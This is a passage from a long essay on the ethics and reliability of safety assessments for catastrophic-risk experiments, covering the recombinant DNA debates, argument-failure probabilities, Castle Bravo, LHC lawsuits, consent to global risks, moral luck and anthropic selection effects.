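
### Safety without purpose

The residents judged only whether the research was safe, and Asilomar had been criticized for the same limitation. The Harvard Crimson's October editorial, *DNA There Is Time to Think* (1976), had urged the board to call for a national debate on the ethics of genetic engineering. It also called for confining all the research for several years to one site, such as the former biological warfare laboratory at Fort Detrick. The board did not propose a single site. Its report called for the widest possible public discussion of the ethics of genetic research, including whether all knowledge is worth pursuing, but treated those questions as outside the board's task. Park and Thacher regretted that the board had not asked who would profit from the research or what else the money could be spent on, though they thought no such committee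 could have gone much further without a popular movement behind it.

George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, later said that the Cambridge debate had focused almost entirely on accidents and ignored the possibility that somebody would alter DNA to cause harm on purpose. Sullivan's instructions had limited the board to the safety of the research, so including residents did not by itself broaden what the board considered.

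Historians still disagree about whether scientists should have kept control. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) concludes from the early history of the NIH guidelines that scientists can regulate themselves. Wright and Weiner think scientists protected their control at Asilomar by deciding in advance what others could discuss. Science journalist Victor McElheny, writing in Xconomy, treats the public fights as a dangerous moment when irrationality nearly derailed useful research. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* is harsher and blames "political demagogues and professional doomsayers".

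McElheny's description fits parts of the council hearings better than it fits the board. Vellucci's monsters and the letter about lingering death are a different kind of argument from the board's 75 hours of testimony and unanimous report. Baskin and colleagues' conclusion is also compatible with much of what the critics say. The NIH guidelines may have worked well as safety rules, but that doesn't show that scientists were entitled to write them alone, or that safety was all the public had a right to discuss.

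## How far a safety calculation can be trusted

The Cambridge residents had asked what evidence lay behind each assurance of safety. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned a similar question into a formula and applied it to the colliders. They point out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its argument is sound. The actual probability also depends on the chance of argument failure, which is when the reasoning contains a mistake its writers didn't notice.

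Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A),

where the vertical bar means "given that". The report supplies only P(X|A). The reader has to judge how likely the argument is to be flawed, and how likely the catastrophe would be in that case.

### From one in a billion to one in a million

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. In the formula, the case where the argument is sound then contributes just under one in a billion, and the case where it is flawed contributes one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

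A report that calls the catastrophe impossible faces the same problem. It sets P(X|A) to zero, which removes the first term of the formula but leaves the second unchanged.

The result depends heavily on P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety calculation is flawed. In the table, the reported risk is fixed at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total chance of catastrophe |
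|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

A bad argument for safety is not evidence of danger, so P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound, need not be large. Jaffe and colleagues overstated the strength of gravity in a RHIC collision by a factor of about 30 billion, and correcting the mistake only strengthens their conclusion. To estimate P(X|not A), one has to judge how likely catastrophe would seem without the argument. Ord and colleagues admit that this is the hardest part of the formula to estimate.

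When a report puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion, doubt about its argument can raise that figure far more than lower it, because there is very little room below it and a great deal above. For middling probabilities, doubt could lower the figure as easily as raise it. For the same reason, the correction hardly matters for ordinary risks, where it might turn 10 per cent into 10.001 per cent.

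### How often scientists make mistakes

To estimate how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues looked first at retractions. Cokol, Iossifov and others found in 2007 that journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. They estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all journals were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones. Hospital staff, who have good reason to be careful, give the wrong dose of a drug about 1 or 2 per cent of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors.

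None of this evidence comes from physics, and Ord and colleagues acknowledge that the hard sciences may do better. Most of the errors in the two journals were also rounding or copying mistakes, which seldom reverse a conclusion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* therefore goes too far when it uses that figure to suggest that the chance of error in the LHC's safety assessment might be one in ten.

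A more recent example comes from particle physics. In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) translated part of a widely cited 2006 paper into a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. He thought an error unlikely, but the paper's main theorem on stability turned out to be false, and he found no sign that anyone had noticed in twenty years. The 2006 paper was one of the first physics research papers that anyone had tried to check this way, though a single paper can't establish an error rate. The mistake affects only borderline cases, so Tooby-Smith doesn't expect it to do much harm to later work.

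Review by colleagues does not always catch such mistakes. In 2007 one of the LHC's magnet units burst during a test because its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces. The mistake had also gone unnoticed in four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002.

### Theories, models and calculations

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer needs a theory of gravity, a model that specifies which bodies matter and where they are, and a calculation. The argument is sound only if all of them are good enough for the purpose:

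P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct).

"Adequate" is a weaker demand than "true". Newton's theory of gravity is not exactly right, but it will do for most asteroids.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age shows how a theory can fail. He worked out from the planet's loss of heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its actual age. Nobody then knew about radioactivity, which supplies extra heat. A calculation can also fail, as when NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 after a contractor's software used imperial units where NASA's expected metric ones. A model can fail by leaving out something that matters. LA-602 conceded this possibility when it said it had analysed only a simple form of burning.

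Longer arguments have more places where a mistake can occur. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in Dar and colleagues' supernova argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of containing one. That is more than a million times the argument's bound of 2 in a billion a year. The comparison is a little unfair, because Dar and colleagues used pessimistic figures that would make up for many small mistakes, though they would not help if the model left out something important.

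### The bomb that was too big

The standard example of model failure is Castle Bravo, the hydrogen bomb test that Ord cites against the Trinity physicists. It took place at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. Published accounts of the predicted yield range from 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) records that the authorities evacuated 236 islanders. Fallout also contaminated 23 Japanese fishermen, whose boat was 14 miles outside the official danger area, and one of them died that September.

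Ord and colleagues give the same explanation as Ord's study of the bomb project: the designers had wrongly left lithium-7 out of their model. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) adds that the same mistake made a later test in the series, Castle Romeo, three times as powerful as predicted.

This explanation is wrong, though it appears in popular histories and in Los Alamos's own internal documents. In *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, Bates and Chadwick (2024) report that the laboratory's modern computer codes show lithium-7 contributing little to Bravo's yield. Because this contradicted what everyone believed, they asked the rival laboratory at Livermore to check, and its codes gave similar results.

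The designers' treatment of lithium-7 was crude, but it was not what made the prediction so poor. It is easy to see why people blamed it, because between March and July 1954 physicists raised their estimate of how readily lithium-7 produces tritium, a fusion fuel, more than sixfold. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other fault, perhaps in the figures for how materials behave under extreme pressure and heat, and think the real reason may never be fully known.

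Bravo still shows that excellent physicists can be wrong by a factor of two or more when lives depend on the answer, but not that they overlooked a reaction that turned out to matter. That supposed oversight had made Bravo a worrying parallel for atmospheric ignition. The correction also reveals a small argument failure in *Probing the Improbable* itself, though the paper's main conclusion still stands.

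### What the argument implies for the LHC

Ord and colleagues asked what the LHC's safety report would have to achieve. If people would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the machine, far more than Kent thought they would, the chance of catastrophe would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million, given a world population of 6.5 billion. Ord and colleagues thought it optimistic to put the chance that the report was seriously flawed at 1 in 10,000. Even at that figure, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent, which they thought it "overly bold" to assume without further argument.

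They concluded that the report should not be the final word. They wanted a group that included people from outside physics to estimate the missing quantities before anyone relied on the report to run the LHC. They did not say that the LHC was dangerous, and they expected it to start anyway.

Whether 0.15 per cent is a bold figure depends on which part of the safety argument is assumed to be wrong. A trapped black hole could threaten the Earth only if gravity were far stronger than expected at short distances and the black hole failed to evaporate, lost its charge and grew quickly. A mistake in the analysis of white dwarfs would make none of these more likely. Suppose a sceptic gave the strong gravity a 1 in 10 chance and the failure to evaporate a 1 in 100 chance. Multiplying these gives 0.1 per cent, before allowing for the other conditions. These numbers are only illustrations, and a critic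 can fairly ask whether the 1 in 100 relies on the theory in dispute. But the remaining danger depends heavily on the flaw, which could be anything from a slip in one section to a fundamental error in modern physics.

### When a second argument helps

A second argument for safety helps because it can still hold if the first fails. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing and the failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for taking this approach. The pair's white-dwarf analysis, for example, matters only if black holes can both survive and lose their charge.

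However, two arguments seldom fail independently. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and one in ten of the mistakes that ruined the first also ruined the second, the chance of both failing would be 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher than if the failures were independent. The predictions that microscopic black holes would evaporate and would lose their charge depend on similar quantum effects, so an error about one would probably extend to the other. The white dwarf argument adds more protection because it rests on observations of stars.

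More evidence of the same kind helps much less. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that one particular white dwarf would have survived by luck if the LHC could make dangerous black holes. Each additional white dwarf makes the number smaller, but if physicists have misunderstood how such stars stop black holes, the same mistake affects the calculation for every star.

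Writing about RHIC in 2000, Kent argued that anyone who claims a risk is below some figure needs at least as much confidence in every assumption behind the claim. He thought normal scientific habits prepare people poorly for this. In everyday research, physicists sensibly ignore ideas that have a 1 per cent chance of being right, because they would get little done if they pursued them all, but 1 per cent is an enormous probability for a global catastrophe.

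### How sure is sure enough

Even someone who knew the chance of argument failure would have to decide whether it was low enough to go ahead. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that such decisions are part of science. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

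His other examples came from the Manhattan Project. He wanted to know what probability of safety its scientists had required before they exploded the first bomb, or before they first started the nuclear reactor they built in Chicago in 1942. He also wondered whether they had ever consciously asked themselves the question in those terms.

The reactor, the Chicago Pile, stood on a university campus in a large city, and its builders controlled it by moving cadmium rods in and out. The bioethicist Jonathan Moreno, a former student of Rudner's, writes in The Hastings Center's *Oppenheimer’s Nuclear Value Judgment Wasn’t the First* that a mistake in the calculations would have destroyed a large part of Chicago. He gives no source, and the claim is almost certainly exaggerated, because a reactor of that type could have overheated and scattered radioactive material but could not have exploded like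 an atomic bomb. Rudner's point still applies to this smaller danger, because the physicists had to decide how sure they needed to be of the reactor's safety on behalf of neighbours who didn't know it was there.

The usual objection is that scientists need only report a probability and can leave the decision to others. Rudner replied that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that it is the right one, which requires the same judgement. This is doubtful as a general claim, since a gambler can have some confidence in a horse without accepting any theory about it. But Rudner's reply fits published risk figures much better. Before Jaffe and colleagues could publish a bound of 2 in 100 billion based on the Moon's survival, they had to decide that iron nuclei were an acceptable substitute for gold.

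If Rudner is right, "no conceivable threat" expresses both a finding about nature and a decision that the evidence was good enough. Physicists may have made that decision well. Rudner objected to scientists making such decisions "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly", because then nobody can examine them.

### The physicists' reply

Many physicists think this approach is wrong because some of their conclusions follow from laws tested so thoroughly that a general allowance for human error doesn't apply. CERN's *Safety of the LHC* points out that each proton in the beam carries about as much energy as a flying mosquito. It also says that, under the established laws of gravity, the LHC cannot make microscopic black holes.

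Critics of a general allowance for error also object that it would make every act look dangerous. In Preposterous Universe's *Talking About LHC Safety* (2008), the physicist Sean Carroll imagined invisible alien spaceships that will destroy the Earth if we *don't* turn on the LHC, a danger that nobody can disprove either. Physics World compares people who argue from "unknown unknowns" to a version of Chicken Little, the fable's hen, who announces that the sky is falling merely because an acorn could have hit her. Jos Engelen, CERN's chief scientist, noted that under quantum mechanics a pen has a non-zero chance of falling through a table, though nobody has ever seen it happen.

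Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of any way dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two fears cancel out. The fear of Carroll's aliens cancels out in the same way, since they might equally object to our turning the machine on. Strangelets and stable black holes are different because physicists had described how they might destroy the Earth and could not rule out every version by theory. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* calls the quantum examples a straw man because no critic had relied on that kind of chance.

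The appeal to established law is stronger, but it covers only the conditions in which people have tested the law. The conclusion that Trinity could not heat enough air relied on little more than the conservation of energy, which has never failed. But CERN's statement about gravity extends relativity to distances far smaller than anyone has measured.

Ord and colleagues also considered whether they might be wrong. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that people should take safety reports at face value. In the first example, the reader would then give 90 per cent weight to one in a billion and 10 per cent weight to one in a million. The result is about one in 10 million, still a hundred times the reported figure.

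### What would settle a particular case

To judge whether a particular report is sound, a reader needs evidence beyond general error rates, and can start by asking how large a mistake would reverse its conclusion. At Trinity, the physicists would have had to be wrong about the bomb's energy by a factor of about a million. By contrast, the Moon bound for RHIC failed under a stricter view of which nuclei and energies counted as similar enough.

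The next step is for people who had no part in the first calculation to repeat it, preferably by another method. A computer can now check the mathematics too. That removes errors in the proof, but the check starts from the assumptions people supply, so it would not reveal a reaction they had left out.

Experiments can test a safety calculation's assumptions if the danger has a small, survivable version. NIH scientists fed altered bacteria to mice, and RHIC's data later tested the theory behind the safety case for the LHC's lead collisions. When no such test exists, trust in the calculation depends more on whether its conclusion needs only laws already tested in the same conditions.

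Finally, somebody has to state what probability of catastrophe is tolerable, because that determines how much of this work is enough. Under Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year, a safety case with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed would pass only if the yearly chance of catastrophe given a flaw were below 1 in 100 billion. No record of past mistakes could support a figure that low. Anyone who holds to that limit must either find a physical law they trust almost completely or refuse to go ahead with the experiment.

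## Whether anyone can accept a risk on behalf of everyone

Even a perfectly reliable safety calculation would not determine who may accept the remaining risk. People often risk their own lives, as Paul Berg was willing to do with his tumour-virus experiment. But each of these experiments, if dangerous at all, endangered people who had never heard of it. Ord objects that no small group has the right to make that decision. The obvious reply is that nobody could have asked everyone for their consent.

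### A veto for everyone

Medicine has an unusually strict rule about accepting risk for someone else. A surgeon who thinks an operation is necessary must still explain the dangers, and must not operate if the patient refuses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that people often defend democracy by appealing to the wisdom of large numbers, whereas informed consent lets one person with no expertise overrule the doctors. *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice* (Asveld, 2006) names scale as one of the most prominent differences between medical and technological practice, since a doctor typically treats one patient at a time.

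In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson considered what would happen if everyone had this veto over the risks that other people create. One resident could forbid another to drive through town, and the driver could forbid that resident to heat a house with coal. He wrote that the result would be "a society of stalemates". If the risk were worldwide, any one of eight billion people could block it. A procedure without the veto may still be fair, but "informed consent" is the wrong name for it, because the people who say no bear the risk anyway. Hansson returned to the term, which is borrowed from medicine, in *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006).

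Limiting the veto to large risks would require a threshold, and Hansson finds no basis for one in theories of rights. He takes up the philosopher Robert Nozick's question of how slight a chance of violating someone's rights must be before imposing it no longer violates them. Stealing a penny is still theft under these theories, so they offer no principled way to rule that a one in a billion chance of killing someone is too small to count. Somebody would have to choose the threshold on other grounds.

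Hansson therefore treats freedom from imposed risk as a right that others may sometimes override, and asks under what conditions they may do so.

### Votes, governments and imagined agreements

A majority vote avoids the stalemate. The majority would also be less able than usual to leave a minority with most of the danger, because a global catastrophe would kill the majority too. But no vote could include everyone at risk. Nobody has ever held a worldwide referendum, and a national one would bind foreigners who could not take part. Even a worldwide vote would leave out people not yet born.

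Representative government has the same gaps, as CERN's constitution shows. In 2008 the laboratory had twenty member states, each with one vote on its governing council, and a simple majority settled most questions. The LHC had the backing of many elected governments, but all were European. The United States had paid $531 million towards the machine and could attend the council's meetings, but had no vote. A worldwide treaty could close this gap. *The Black Hole Case* describes a hypothetical "Worldwide Accelerator Safety Administration" with the power to set binding standards, but no such body exists. Governments also make decisions for future citizens, for example when they borrow money, but those citizens can't vote them out.

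Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to under fair conditions, such as not knowing what place in society they will occupy. This imagined agreement can include foreigners and future generations. Hansson objects that reasonable people follow different rules for dealing with risk. Someone who weighs every outcome by its probability would accept a one in a billion chance of extinction for a large enough benefit, while someone who wants above all to avoid the worst outcome would refuse. Nobody has shown that the two would reach an agreement. A philosopher can assume that everyone follows the same rule, but then that rule already determines whether the risk is acceptable, without any need for an agreement.

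The collider debate supports Hansson's view. Thoughtful people discussing the same kind of experiment proposed limits on the yearly chance of killing everyone that ranged from one in a billion to one in 10²².

### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson's own proposal begins with a case where choosing the option with fewer expected deaths seems unfair. Gas is leaking in a factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who would have a 90 per cent chance of dying, or release the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths instead of 10, but Hansson thinks a rational manager might refuse to expose one person to so high a risk.

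Everyone runs the same risk of a global catastrophe, so the risk is not unfairly distributed, but the benefits of the experiment may go mostly to a few.

Hansson concludes that people may be put in danger only within an "equitable social system for risk-taking" from which they gain. Drivers endanger one another, but they all gain from being able to drive. The exchange can also be indirect. People may breathe fumes from a factory whose goods they never buy but use goods from a distant factory, whose neighbours breathe its fumes and use goods from the first. Hansson added "equitable" to rule out a society in which workers do all the dangerous jobs and are only slightly better off than they would be outside it.

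This rule deals with borders and future people better than the others because it depends on what people receive rather than whether they voted. A farmer in Bolivia or a child born in 2100 could be part of a fair exchange, though it is less clear that the colliders offered them one. Johnson, a law professor, argues that physicists get a great deal from such machines, including their careers, while most people get little and practical spin-offs come by luck. One of those spin-offs was the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee invented at CERN partly to manage the information involved in planning the LHC. Nobody could have promised that in advance. A better defense is that basic science as a whole has given the public benefits worth many times its cost, and that each experiment is part of that system.

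This defence is weak because it depends on the exchange continuing. A person who loses from one risk can gain from others, and an injured driver can receive compensation, but extinction would end the exchange and leave nothing to offset the loss. Hansson makes a similar argument about expected deaths. Luck evens out over thousands of decisions about car safety, he argues, but no number of good decisions can make up for a nuclear war. His rule can therefore justify a worldwide risk only if the risk is extremely small and the benefits spread widely, and someone still has to judge whether they do.

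### The authority behind each decision

The leaders of the Manhattan Project acted for a government at war, which has broad powers to put people in danger, but the project was secret, so almost no one could object. The managers of Brookhaven and CERN invited physicists to review their machines and then decided for themselves whether the findings were good enough, though governments had paid for both laboratories. The biologists at Asilomar had no legal power over anyone until the NIH adopted their rules. Only the Cambridge council answered to voters who lived near the laboratories, but an epidemic could have spread beyond the city, where the council had no authority.

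### The collider lawsuits

Two people who had no say in the LHC went to court to stop it. On 21 March 2008 Walter Wagner, a retired nuclear safety officer living in Hawaii, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish writer, filed suit without a lawyer in Hawaii's federal court. They sued CERN, the US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and Fermilab, the American physics laboratory that had helped to build the magnets, and warned that the collider might create strangelets, black holes and magnetic monopoles.

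The plaintiffs' main argument relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires American agencies to study the environmental effects of any "major Federal action" before they take it. Winning would have brought only a pause while officials wrote the study. *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, 2008) records that the United States contributed less than 10 per cent of the $5.84 billion construction cost and that American agencies helped to build 38 of about 1,890 magnets. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case on 26 September. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world?* (2009) gives the small American share as one of her reasons. American involvement was too slight to count as a major federal action, so she had no jurisdiction and did not rule on whether the LHC was safe. She had already rejected a claim based on Europe's precautionary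 principle because the principle was not part of American law.

Gillmor took the plaintiffs seriously, writing that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists" and suggesting that it belonged in politics. But American politics offered Wagner and Sancho little help, because the government had told her that it had no vote at CERN. Congress could at most have cut the money for American scientists working there.

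A second ruling, in 2010, had the same outcome. Zyga (2010), in *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court*, reports that the court found Wagner had failed to show a "credible threat of harm" and that the United States still did not control the machine. The first reason relates more closely to the physics, but the court ruled without a trial at which experts on both sides gave evidence.

Suing CERN directly was no easier. Its treaties with Switzerland and France protect it from those countries' courts and require only that it provide another way to settle disputes, such as arbitration. The treaties don't apply in the United States, but an American court needs an adequate connection before it can exercise power over an organisation in Geneva. The legal website Conflict of Laws expressed disappointment that Gillmor could dismiss the case on purely domestic grounds. Her ruling did not settle which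 country's courts, if any, may hear a case about a danger to the whole world.

Another group asked the European Court of Human Rights to halt the start-up. On 29 August 2008 the court refused in a brief e-mail that gave no reasons. A third challenge went to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. In 2010 that court declined to take up the case, saying that the complainant had not coherently explained how the experiments could do such damage and that a general distrust of physics was not enough.

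Courts can still act against a mere risk. *The Black Hole Case* describes a dispute from 1946 in which a Kentucky railway wanted to stop a coal company from removing the pillars that held up its mine. The trial judge thought a landslide was very unlikely to hit a passing train. The appeal court overruled him and wrote that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, this would give every train passenger the veto that Hansson thinks would paralyse society, but courts don't usually take it literally. In 1892 a New York court refused to stop a builder from blasting rock, even though he had already damaged the house next door, because a general ban on blasting would have ended public building in the city.

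### Judging the assessors

Eric Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* argues that judges could have dealt with the LHC without mastering the physics. A judge can't check whether a white dwarf would stop a black hole, but judges routinely ask what witnesses stand to gain and how they reached their opinions. The paper proposes that they ask the same questions of the people who vouch for an experiment.

Judges would look first at the reviewers' stake in the result. Most of the LHC's safety group worked in CERN's own theory division. Mangano, who co-wrote the main paper on black holes, was one of them, and CERN had already approved a visiting post for his co-author, Giddings. Johnson remarks that a drug company would cause an enormous scandal if it tried to sell a medicine on the word of its own employees. He is less reliable on RHIC, where he counts three of the four reviewers as experimenters who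 planned to use the machine, while Kapusta counts two.

Group loyalty can mislead even reviewers with nothing to gain. Particle physicists form a small community, and a physicist with private doubts has little reason to voice them. If the machine runs safely, the doubter looks foolish, and if the doubter stops it, nobody will find out who was right. Johnson describes a talk at CERN in 2008 in which John Ellis asked anyone who thought microscopic black holes would be stable to raise a hand, then reminded the audience that he was holding a laser. Ellis was joking, and Johnson probably makes too much of it. A 2007 *New Yorker* interview with CERN's chief scientist, Jos Engelen, is better evidence. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, he said that officials had instructions to call the probability of disaster zero rather than very small.

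Johnson also wants judges to put less trust in a theory that is new or still in dispute. Ellis himself called the physics of microscopic black holes "a fast moving subject". Giddings and Mangano cited a single 2007 paper for five of the eight white dwarfs in the safety case, whose authors could hardly have known that anyone would use their measurements to judge the safety of the Earth. Shortly before the LHC started, the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued that black holes might still be dangerous, and Giddings and Mangano answered only some of his points. Johnson also sees the changes in the safety argument since 1999 as a reason for doubt.

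In his later papers he suggests comparing what scientists say about their own experiments with what they say about other people's risks. The physicist Lisa Randall called the danger from LHC black holes "essentially nonexistent" and was content to rely on experts. But when she wrote about the financial crisis, she warned that experts can be short-sighted, have conflicts of interest and overlook unlikely events. She noticed the tension and admitted that she did not quite know what to do about it.

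Johnson also uses numbers to argue that physicists tolerate more danger than the public would. They announce a new particle only when chance alone would produce such strong evidence less than about once in 3.5 million times, yet the first RHIC review called a bound of 1 in 10,000 on the end of the world "comfortable". The reviewers later withdrew the phrase, so it was probably more a mistake than a sign of how much risk they would accept. In 2009 Johnson wrongly gave the bound as 1 in 5,000, which he later corrected.

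### Whether the tests would stop harmless science

Johnson sees a danger in his own proposal. If judges stopped every experiment they could not understand, he writes, frivolous objectors could use them as "marionettes" to block any complicated research. He therefore insists that any method allow either side to win.

His tests probably do not meet this condition. When he applied them to the LHC, the result looked "unpromising for CERN", though he left it to a judge to decide whether to stop the machine. Most frontier experiments would do just as badly, because their theory is new and the people who understand it want to see the results. The test of whether a laboratory has changed its arguments is particularly awkward, because it counts against a laboratory that improves its safety case in reply to critics, as CERN did in 2008, and favours one that ignores them.

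The tests also measure how far to trust an assurance rather than how dangerous the experiment is, so a panel of employees may still be right that it is safe. Johnson's own example of the space shuttle Challenger suggests that judges could reasonably give more weight to a specific, unanswered warning from people who know the equipment than to general facts about who employs whom. Before the launch in 1986, engineers at a contractor warned that rubber seals in the booster rockets would fail in the cold, and managers went ahead anyway.

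A judge who imposed a permanent ban would also be deciding for everyone, with no more mandate from the rest of the world than CERN's council had. An order to wait for an independent review would be easier to justify, because it would put nobody in new danger and not end the research. The delay need not have been long by the standards of such a project. In September 2008, nine days after the LHC started, a faulty electrical connection wrecked part of it, and repairs kept it shut for about fourteen months.

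## What the absence of catastrophe shows

Neither collider destroyed the Earth. RHIC made its last collisions on 6 February 2026, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *A Smashing Success* (2026). On 14 June, the LHC made its last collisions before a four-year upgrade, according to CERN's *Final collisions, new horizons*. The absence of catastrophe does not by itself prove that the laboratories were right and their critics wrong.

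That conclusion fails to distinguish between whether an act was dangerous, whether the people responsible had good reason to believe it safe, and whether they deserve blame. Suppose a man points a gun at a friend as a joke and pulls the trigger without checking the chamber, which happens to be empty. The friend was never in danger, but the man had no good reason to believe this, and most people would blame him. Now suppose a doctor gives a well-tested drug to a patient with an undetectable allergy to it. The drug was dangerous to that patient, but the doctor had good reason to think it safe and did nothing wrong.

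The Trinity test could not have ignited the atmosphere, because no bomb could. But the explosion did not show whether the scientists had checked this properly beforehand. Bethe's reasoning was as good before the test as after it. If Compton relied on calculations he had never read, as Bethe recalled, the harmless result did not make that any wiser.

### Blame and luck

People often do let the result affect how much they blame someone. The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel called this moral luck, which occurs when we rightly judge someone even though much of what we judge them for was outside their control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) quotes Williams recalling that he expected the phrase to sound like an oxymoron, since many people think morality is the one thing luck cannot affect.

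Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, describes a drunk driver whose car swerves on to the pavement. The driver has committed a fairly minor offence if nobody is there, but will probably face a manslaughter charge if people die, though the recklessness is the same. Nagel suggests that in cases of negligence we seem to multiply the fault by the seriousness of the outcome. He admits that this looks irrational, but thinks we keep doing it even after someone persuades us that we shouldn't.

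Nagel writes that some acts are "so risky, that no results can make them all right." He therefore does not treat blame as simply recklessness multiplied by the resulting harm, a rule under which anyone who risked the whole world and caused no harm would deserve no blame.

Williams used a different example, loosely based on the painter Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family to paint in Tahiti without knowing whether he has the talent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, Williams thought rational justification was partly a matter of luck, so only success could justify the choice. A defender of the Manhattan Project might say the same of building a bomb that could easily have failed to work. But this argument applies only to what the gamble was meant to achieve. Gauguin's paintings might count in favour of his leaving, but the physicists can't take credit for the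 air not burning.

Another reason not to let results decide the blame for risking extinction is that nobody would survive to assign blame if things went wrong. Judging by results at least punishes some reckless drivers, those unlucky enough to cause harm, but for a risk of extinction the only verdict anyone could ever reach would be an acquittal. It makes more sense to judge such decisions by what people knew, and what they could have found out, before they acted.

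### What survivors can infer

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that survival is weaker evidence of a small danger than people think, because of an observer selection effect: only those who survived a risk can look back on it. If some cosmic disaster sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, anyone able to study the past would still find that their own planet had escaped, because the inhabitants of planets that were hit would be dead.

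Tegmark and Bostrom therefore looked for evidence of catastrophes that people on Earth could have survived and observed. If a neighbouring planet had collapsed into a black hole or a ball of strange matter, astronomers would have detected its gravitational pull on the other planets. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed this way in 4.6 billion years. Many stars have also lasted more than 10 billion years.

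This does not work for a collapse of the vacuum, which would kill observers as soon as they could see it. For that danger, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date the Earth formed. If disasters strike a region at random, once every τ years on average, its chance of surviving until time *t* is e^(−*t*/τ). The later a planet forms, the longer its region must survive before anyone can live there. With τ at one billion years, a planet that formed five billion years after another would be about 150 times less likely to produce observers, other things being equal. Almost all observers would then live on planets that formed early.

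The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom combined this date with a model of how many habitable planets formed at each time. They did not need to know how long intelligent life takes to evolve, because that delay reduces the chances of early and late planets by the same factor. They found that τ, the average time between sterilising disasters, is at least 2.5 billion years with 95 per cent confidence and at least 1.1 billion with 99.9 per cent confidence. They rounded the 99.9 per cent result to no more than one such disaster per billion years.

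To apply this to colliders, they used the RHIC safety review's claim that nature would cause any such disaster at least 1,000 times as often as a collider would. That puts the risk from a collider at no more than one in a trillion (10⁻¹²) a year. This bound equals the limit Calogero proposed but is 1,000 times higher than Kent's.

The bound is only as reliable as the claim that the same events occur in nature. That claim is secure for vacuum decay but weaker for slow strangelets and black holes. The method cannot be used for acts that have no natural counterpart. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their bound does not generally apply to disasters that become possible only with new technology, such as nuclear war or engineered microbes. Exploding a plutonium bomb in the air had no natural precedent in 1945, so Oppenheimer could not have inferred from the age of the Earth that it was safe.

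### A dispute about the selection effect

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who rely on the historical record systematically underestimate the risk of disasters that could have wiped them out. In its example, a supervolcano has a 50 per cent chance of erupting in each period, and each eruption has a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone. Survivors would expect the geological record to show an eruption in only about one period in eleven, so they would underestimate the risk by a factor of 5.5. Some philosophers deny that survivors need to correct their estimates.

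Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but thinks it leaves out the most important evidence, that anyone survived for so long. If eruptions were that frequent and deadly, life would have only about a 6 in a million chance of lasting 20 periods. A long history is therefore strong evidence against such a high rate, and when both effects are counted, the observed frequency is a fair guide.

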